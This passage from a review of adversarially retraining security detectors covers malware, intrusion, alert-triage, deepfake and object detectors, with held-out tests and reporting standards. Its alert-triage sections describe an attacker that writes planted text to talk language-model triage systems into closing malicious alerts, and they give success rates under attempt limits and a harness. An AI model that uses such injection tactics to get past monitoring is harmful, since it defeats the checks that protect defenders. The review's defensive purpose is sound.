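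A second cycle, run for one neural network, provides more useful evidence. A new attacker trained from scratch against the retrained detector reduced its F1 to 0.31. If there were few false alarms, the detector caught only about 18% of the attacks. Retraining did make the attacker's job harder, since the new attacker trained for 1,200 episodes, compared with 500 for the earlier one that had reduced F1 to 0. The second retraining brought F1 on the ordinary test set back to 0.9998, but the experiment ended without testing the detector against a third attacker.

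In the same experiment, the first retraining lowered F1 on the ordinary test set from 0.9999 to 0.9997. A rule that required improvement on ordinary data would have rejected the new detector, even though it resisted attacks better. It seems more sensible to require improvement against a fresh attack and allow a small, fixed loss on ordinary traffic.

Ioannou and colleagues also tried using a second detector to select evasions for the training data. With two of the weaker selecting detectors and the attacker that explored most widely, average F1 after retraining was 0.2 lower than without selection. They suggest that these detectors selected too few evasions for the model to learn from. Average accuracy fell by 0.0092. Attacks make up 4.6% of the test data, so accuracy would fall by that amount if one of five retrained models stopped flagging anything. If that is the explanation, the replacement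 rule should have rejected that model.

### A defender who chooses how to update

In practice, the defender may not have enough labelled data to retrain the detector fully after every attack. In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of update as part of a game. They divide network traffic into 120 batches. In each turn, the attacker learns to alter malicious packets to get them past the current detector, and the defender then updates the detector using the altered packets and new traffic. The attacker thus deliberately causes drift, the term for changes in the data over time.

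The defender learns to choose among four updates:

- Online learning trains on a small random sample of recent traffic.
- Active learning asks analysts to label the packets about which the detector is least certain.
- Continual learning combines typical packets with uncertain ones, to preserve older knowledge.
- Pseudo-labelling treats the detector's own confident verdicts as correct labels.

The defender's reward for an update is 50 times the gain in accuracy minus 10 times the share of the training data used, or a flat 10 once accuracy passes a threshold. For example, the reward for a gain of two percentage points using 5% of the data is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average reward was 0.22 for active learning, 0.15 for online learning, −1.47 for continual learning and −4.66 for pseudo-labelling. Pseudo-labelling is risky here because it can label successful evasions as harmless.

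Rivas and colleagues report that the defender can raise accuracy by 30% with two or three updates of 25 to 30 samples each. This gain appears to reflect recovery on data that has already changed, before the attacker responds again. The table shows the results when the attacker did respond, averaged over three attacker learning algorithms. The ACI-IoT figures are balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

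| Traffic | Before the update, no attack | Before the update, under attack | After the update, no attack | After the update, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS 2017 | 96.9% | 66.1% | 93.9% | 77.3% |
| ACI-IoT | 95.2% | 69.2% | 83.9% | 67.5% |

On CIC-IDS, the updated detector was 11 points more accurate under attack but 3 points less accurate on unaltered traffic. On ACI-IoT, it was 11 points less accurate on unaltered traffic and no more accurate under attack. A rule like Ioannou and colleagues' would probably have rejected the ACI-IoT update, and accepted the CIC-IDS one if the rule allowed a 3-point loss.

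### Attackers who take turns

A group of attackers can also try to mislead the retraining. One retraining may stop them all if they use similar changes, but if their changes differ, analysts have to divide their labels among several problems, and a defender who drops old cases may again become vulnerable to a strategy the detector had already learned to block.

Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained groups of attackers to differ from one another. Besides a reward for getting past the detector, attacker n received

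cos(Cₙ, Pₙ) − the average of cos(Cₙ, Cⱼ) over the other attackers j

where Pₙ is its current change to a packet and Cₙ is the sum of its changes so far. The cosine is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. An attacker that keeps to its own strategy earns 0 if all the others use the same one, and 1 if their strategies are unrelated to it.

The attackers then took turns, and the defender retrained after each one. Each retraining brought average accuracy back to between 88% and 98%, but the next attacker always reduced it again. Rivas and Piplai conclude that retraining prepares the defender mainly for changes it has already seen and leaves it vulnerable to new strategies.

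Their other experiment, in which each attacker had three consecutive rounds before the next took over, casts doubt on that explanation. The table compares the accuracy immediately after each attack, with the same limit on the size of the changes.

| Round | A different attacker each time | The same attacker each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| 2 | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 4.3% | – |

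Accuracy fell just as fast when the same attacker returned, so rotating strategies probably had little to do with the decline. Something else about the repeated rounds may have caused it, such as more effective attacks or a detector that became more fragile with each retraining. A comparison with attackers trained without the reward for being different would help settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

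Rivas and Piplai also say that their attackers reduced accuracy to an average of 35%, compared with about 68% in earlier work by Rivas and colleagues. The figures aren't comparable. An accuracy near zero is possible only if almost all the packets are attacks, but the CIC-IDS data in the earlier study were balanced between attacks and harmless traffic. When Rivas and Piplai included harmless and unaltered malicious packets, average accuracy after the four attacks was about 61%. The earlier attacker could also make only changes meant to keep each packet working, such as adjusting its time-to-live value, while the newer attackers could alter any of 1,825 features within a fixed limit.

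## Whether the gains hold against other attackers

A detector that trains on one attacker's evasions may learn little beyond that attacker's techniques. Xu and colleagues' retrained website detector, for example, still missed about half of the attacks from a method it hadn't trained on. The risk is greater with a bandit attacker, because most of its evasions may rely on a single arm.

### Four levels of test

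A defender can test the retrained detector with four kinds of attacker, which have less and less in common with the one that produced the training cases:

1. **The same attacker on new samples.** The defender freezes the strategy that the attacker learned and applies it to files held out of training. This shows whether the detector has merely memorised the training files.
2. **A new learner with the same arms.** Another bandit, perhaps with a different algorithm, attacks the retrained detector from scratch. It can switch to arms that the first attacker neglected.
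3. **An attacker with held-out arms.** None of its kinds of attack appeared in the training cases.
4. **An attacker who invents new moves.** A person or a language model composes attacks that nobody listed in advance.

Jurečková and colleagues ended their malware loop with a new run of MAB-Malware, so the final test used a new learner with the same arms.

Testing a detector on the kinds of attack it was trained on doesn't show how well it handles new ones, even if the training covered many kinds. *NeuroTrace* (2026), a study of altered images, trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and then measures its accuracy on each of them. The paper explicitly avoids calling this a test on unseen attacks. For that test, it trains on attacks that use full access to the target model and tests on attacks that don't, then does the reverse.

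The evasion rate doesn't have to rise from one level to the next. A held-out arm may be easy for any detector to catch, and an attacker that invents new attacks may invent weak ones. The defender should therefore also run every test attacker against the original detector, to see how much of the result comes from retraining.

### Unfamiliar attacks in alert triage

In a study of alert triage, Canale trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide which alerts to close as harmless. Canale left ten of the 26 attack types out of training and used them to test the model. Some versions received only supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce correct answers, while others received reinforcement learning afterward. The table gives the share of alerts each version closed. A version should close false positives but not attack alerts.

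| Training | Familiar attacks closed, of 170 | Held-out attacks closed, of 83 | False positives closed, of 159 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (three runs) | 14.1–33.5% | 56.6–85.5% | 94.3–98.7% |
| The same, with a larger penalty for closing attacks (two runs) | 13.5–17.6% | 43.4–69.9% | 96.2% |

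Every version did much worse on held-out types, closing 2.6 to 5.5 times as large a share of them as of familiar types. A second pass of supervised training improved results on both held-out and familiar types. Reinforcement learning worsened results on both, although it removed more false positives.

When Canale trained the model on all the attack types, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts the model closed from 26.9% to 15.6%, in a single run. A defender who tested only on familiar attack types would probably have adopted the method.

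The rewards may explain why the model closed too many alerts. It earned 1 point for closing a false positive and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to an analyst earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it on earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4. The model may close unfamiliar attacks because it gives them a low p. Canale calls this a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. Raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 lowers the cut-off to about 0.15, but it reduced mistakes on held-out attack types in only one of the two runs.

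The held-out test was also narrow. Only four of the ten attack types produced any of the 83 alerts, and one of them, using emergency access without an incident to justify it, produced 56. After one pass of supervised training, the model closed 25 of those 56 alerts and 5 of the other 27, so the overall rate of 36.1% mostly reflects how it handled that one type.

Hand-tuned rules had the same problem. Canale wrote ten more attack types after tuning the rules, which found 85% of attacks of the earlier types but 22% of the later ones. The complete system, which ends with Gemini 4, found 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types and 14 of 81 of the later ones. The later types may also be harder for any detector to find, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

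### An attacker who writes its own text

Canale's adaptive attacker comes closest to one who invents new moves, because a language model wrote new text at each attempt. Against Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, it succeeded within eight attempts in 56% of the cases it attacked.

Canale then put the model behind a "harness", a fixed rule that limits which alerts the model can close. The model normally closes an alert if it classifies the alert as harmless with a confidence of at least 0.7. Under the harness, its confidence must be at least 0.9, and the alert's risk score must be below 0.9. The risk score comes from earlier stages that don't use a language model, so getting the model to classify a high-risk alert as harmless isn't enough to close it.

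With the harness, the attacker succeeded within eight attempts in 30% of cases. That is about 8 of only 27 cases, compared with about 15 without the harness. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 14–50% with the harness and 35–75% without it. In a separate test without an adaptive attacker, the harness raised false positives from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. The confidence limit did not help with the models that Canale had trained, because all their answers had a stated confidence of 0.9.

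This experiment doesn't show whether hardening carries over to an inventive attacker, since flash-lite hadn't trained on the attacker's texts. Canale did test the trained Qwen models on texts written for flash-lite and Gemini 4. The model trained by reinforcement learning on all attack types closed 5 of 34 cases without planted text, and 11 when the attacker could pick the best of these existing texts. An attacker who wrote new texts for this model might have done better.

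### Industrial control

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for industrial control systems on laboratory equipment that mixes liquids. The simulated attacker was a pair of programs trained together by reinforcement learning to disrupt the process without triggering an alarm. The researchers then trained the detectors on these attacks.

The following table gives recall, the share of attacks caught, for the attacker's slow and inconspicuous strategy. The figures are averages over five neural-network detectors, calculated from the paper's results.

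| What the attacker knows about the detector | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 69% |
| Some of its workings | 32% | 46% |
| Everything | 0.1% | 6% |

Training helped most against the partly informed attacker. Against the fully informed one, the detectors still missed about 94% of attacks. Pasikhani and colleagues report better F1 scores against the attacker with no knowledge, but recall hardly changed for this strategy, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. Even after training, about 40% of the alarms in that test were false.

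A second experiment compared combinations of defences. Three detectors working together had a recall of 0.33. With adversarial training, recall was 0.49 in the row labelled "vs static attacker" and 0.45 in the one labelled "vs adaptive attacker". It is unclear whether these labels describe the attacker used in the test or the one used in training. If they describe the test, the gain was 0.04 smaller against an attacker that could adapt. If they describe the training, the adaptive attacker produced slightly worse training cases than the static one.

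The baseline is also uncertain, because each row may add one defence to the row above it. If so, the right baseline is the row just before adversarial training, which had already reached 0.39, and the gain in the adaptive row is 6 points instead of the 12 measured from 0.33. The best combination had a recall of 0.52, so it missed almost half of the attacks. The table has no false alarm rates or confidence intervals, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from simply flagging more events.

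### Repeated rounds of adversarial patches

Object detectors are a different kind of system, which find and label things in an image. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) studied patches, which are patterns that stop the object detector YOLOv10 from recognising people. In each round, they optimised one or three patches against the current model, then trained the next version on images containing those patches. They tested every version with other patches made in the same way but kept out of training.

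Each model's score is its average precision, which combines the share of people it finds with the share of its detections that are right. The score was 0.59 on ordinary images and 0.52 when plain grey squares covered part of some people. When each version trained only on the latest patch, the test patches lowered the score by another 0.10 on average.

Training on three new patches per round helped, but each version of the model performed better against patches like its own training patches than the next version did. This forgetting disappeared when the researchers kept all earlier patches in the training data. Even so, new patches aimed at a hardened model still worked, and training restored only part of the lost performance.

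The attacks may have improved along with the defence. Bayer and colleagues tried the patches on 21 other object detectors that had not been hardened. When training had included all earlier patches, patches from later rounds tended to do more damage, although the trend was uneven. A defender who keeps a collection of mined cases should protect it, because the cases may also work against other people's systems.

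All the test patches came from one optimisation method with full access to the model, so even the partial recovery was shown only against new patches from a familiar kind of attacker. Bayer and colleagues also warn that other settings might produce stronger patches. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to make, which limited them to a few rounds, and they can't say whether the process eventually stabilises.

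### More varied training attacks

The obvious reply to the objection is to train on a wider range of attackers. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested this with five detectors of faked faces. They retrained each detector either on images altered to fool it or on images altered to fool several detectors. They kept the number of altered images the same, so only the variety changed.

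The table gives the attacker's success rate, averaged over three attack methods. "Other model" means the attacker prepared the images on a different detector from the one it was trying to fool. The new data came from a second collection that used a different face-swapping method.

| Training attacks | Same data, same model | Same data, other model | New data, same model | New data, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
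| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Multi-step, one model | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Multi-step, several models | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| Single-step, one model | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Single-step, several models | 31.0% | 25.1% | 58.8% | 55.7% |

Variety clearly helped on familiar data. With multi-step attacks, it more than halved the success rate of attackers who used another model. On new data, most of the benefit disappeared, and training on single-step attacks against one model made the detectors considerably easier to fool. Ordinary accuracy on the original data barely changed, so it did not reveal this weakness.

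Serrano and colleagues also prepared all the test images on the original detectors, before retraining made them harder to fool. An attacker who worked on the retrained versions would probably have succeeded more often.

Some detectors generalise well to types of attack they weren't trained on. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes one that was trained on two methods of altering images and caught 98% to 100% of images altered by four others. Another detector in the same comparison caught only 15% to 45%, so generalisation depends heavily on the design. But these images were made to fool only an image classifier, and an attacker who also tries to fool the detector is harder to stop. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, trained detectors on images that target both systems at once, and report much better detection of such attacks.

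In *Learning to Verify*, the attacker worked directly against the detector's score. Including adaptive attacks in the detector's training reduced the share of attacks that got past it from 99.8% to 53.8% on CIFAR-10 images, with the threshold set to flag 5% of unaltered images.

Testing a detector against more than one attacker is as important as training it on several. Canale cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences for language models. Holding some arms out of training reveals some of these failures before an attacker does, though it doesn't harden the detector by itself. The defender can hold out each arm in turn, retrain on the rest, and test the detector on the arm it hasn't seen. *FeatureLens* (2025) does something similar for altered images, with 16 combinations of training and test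 attacks.

### Limiting and watching repeated attempts

The defender can also make learning harder by limiting attempts. Canale's results give a direct estimate of the benefit, because the success rate within a given number of attempts is also the rate under that limit. Against flash-lite, a limit of four attempts would have reduced the attacker's success rate from 56% to 37%, and a limit of one would have reduced it to 22%. Against Gemini 4, where the attacker made up to four attempts, a limit would have made no difference, because every success came on the first attempt.

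Query limits seem most useful after hardening has forced attackers to make many queries per evasion. In the malware loop, a limit of 100 queries would probably have stopped few evasions of the undefended detectors, but it would have prevented the only one that remained after the last retraining. But a limit works only if the defender can link the queries to the same attacker, and an attacker with a copy of the detector can test evasions on it without using up the limit.

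Repeated attempts can also be evidence of an attack. Flash-lite classified the case as malicious after about 85% of the attacker's attempts, and Gemini 4 did so after 81%. A defender could send a case to an analyst after the first malicious verdict and ignore later verdicts. Most retries would then come too late, and the attacker's success rate should fall towards the first-attempt rate of 22%. Canale didn't test this rule, so its effect on harmless activity is unknown. The attacks on Blacklight showed that an attacker can learn what triggers a defence.

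In Canale's complete system, the adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. It twice persuaded Gemini 4 to close an alert, but each attack had triggered another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. The result is encouraging, but with only seven cases, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as about 35%.

### What a report of hardening should contain

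A claim that retraining has hardened a detector needs at least the false alarm rate, the evasion rate with held-out arms, the number of attempts per success, and a confidence interval for each rate. In the invented example below, each attack gets up to 50 attempts, and brackets show 95% intervals. A new learner attacks each detector from scratch, and an evasion counts only if it still works as an attack.

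| Measure | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 20,000 harmless events | 1.0% (0.9–1.1%) | 1.2% (1.1–1.4%) |
| Evasion rate, training arms, 200 attacks | 80% (74–85%) | 5% (3–9%) |
| Evasion rate, held-out arms, 200 attacks | 60% (53–67%) | 25% (20–31%) |
| Attempts per success, held-out arms | 45 | 170 |

The held-out arms show a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the second row, which alone would suggest that retraining had nearly solved the problem. An attacker with new moves might do better than 25%.

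Attempts per success should count the attempts made in failed attacks. The 150 failed attacks on the retrained detector used 7,500 attempts and the 50 successful ones used 1,000. That gives 8,500 / 50 = 170 attempts per success. Averaging over only the successful attacks would give 20 and make evasion look much easier than it was.

The defender should set the threshold before the test and then measure the false alarms it produces. Canale set thresholds on some simulated worlds, aiming for at most ten false alarms a day. On seven new worlds, the better systems averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 a day, but each exceeded ten in two to four of those worlds. On a collection of real malware and harmless files, a threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.1% produced a rate of 0.62% in one later month.

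An average over attack types can hide a serious weakness, because an attacker will look for the type that works best. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) therefore defines how well a detector generalises as its performance against the worst attack:

Gen(D) = min over a in 𝒜 of P(D, a)

where P(D, a) is the performance of detector D against attack a, and 𝒜 is the set of all attacks. Nobody can test all attacks, so a report can give only the worst result among those it tried. It should name that type and its sample size, because the worst of many small samples may look bad by chance.

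The confidence intervals also have to account for similarities between alerts of the same type and for variation between training runs. If a detector tends to catch or miss a whole type of attack, Canale's 83 held-out alerts carry little more information than the four attack types they came from. Canale's three reinforcement learning runs differed only in the order of the data and other random choices, but they closed 57%, 67% and 86% of the held-out attacks. The usual 95% interval for a single run with 83 alerts would extend only about 10 percentage points either way, too little to cover this variation, so a defender should repeat the training several times and report every result.
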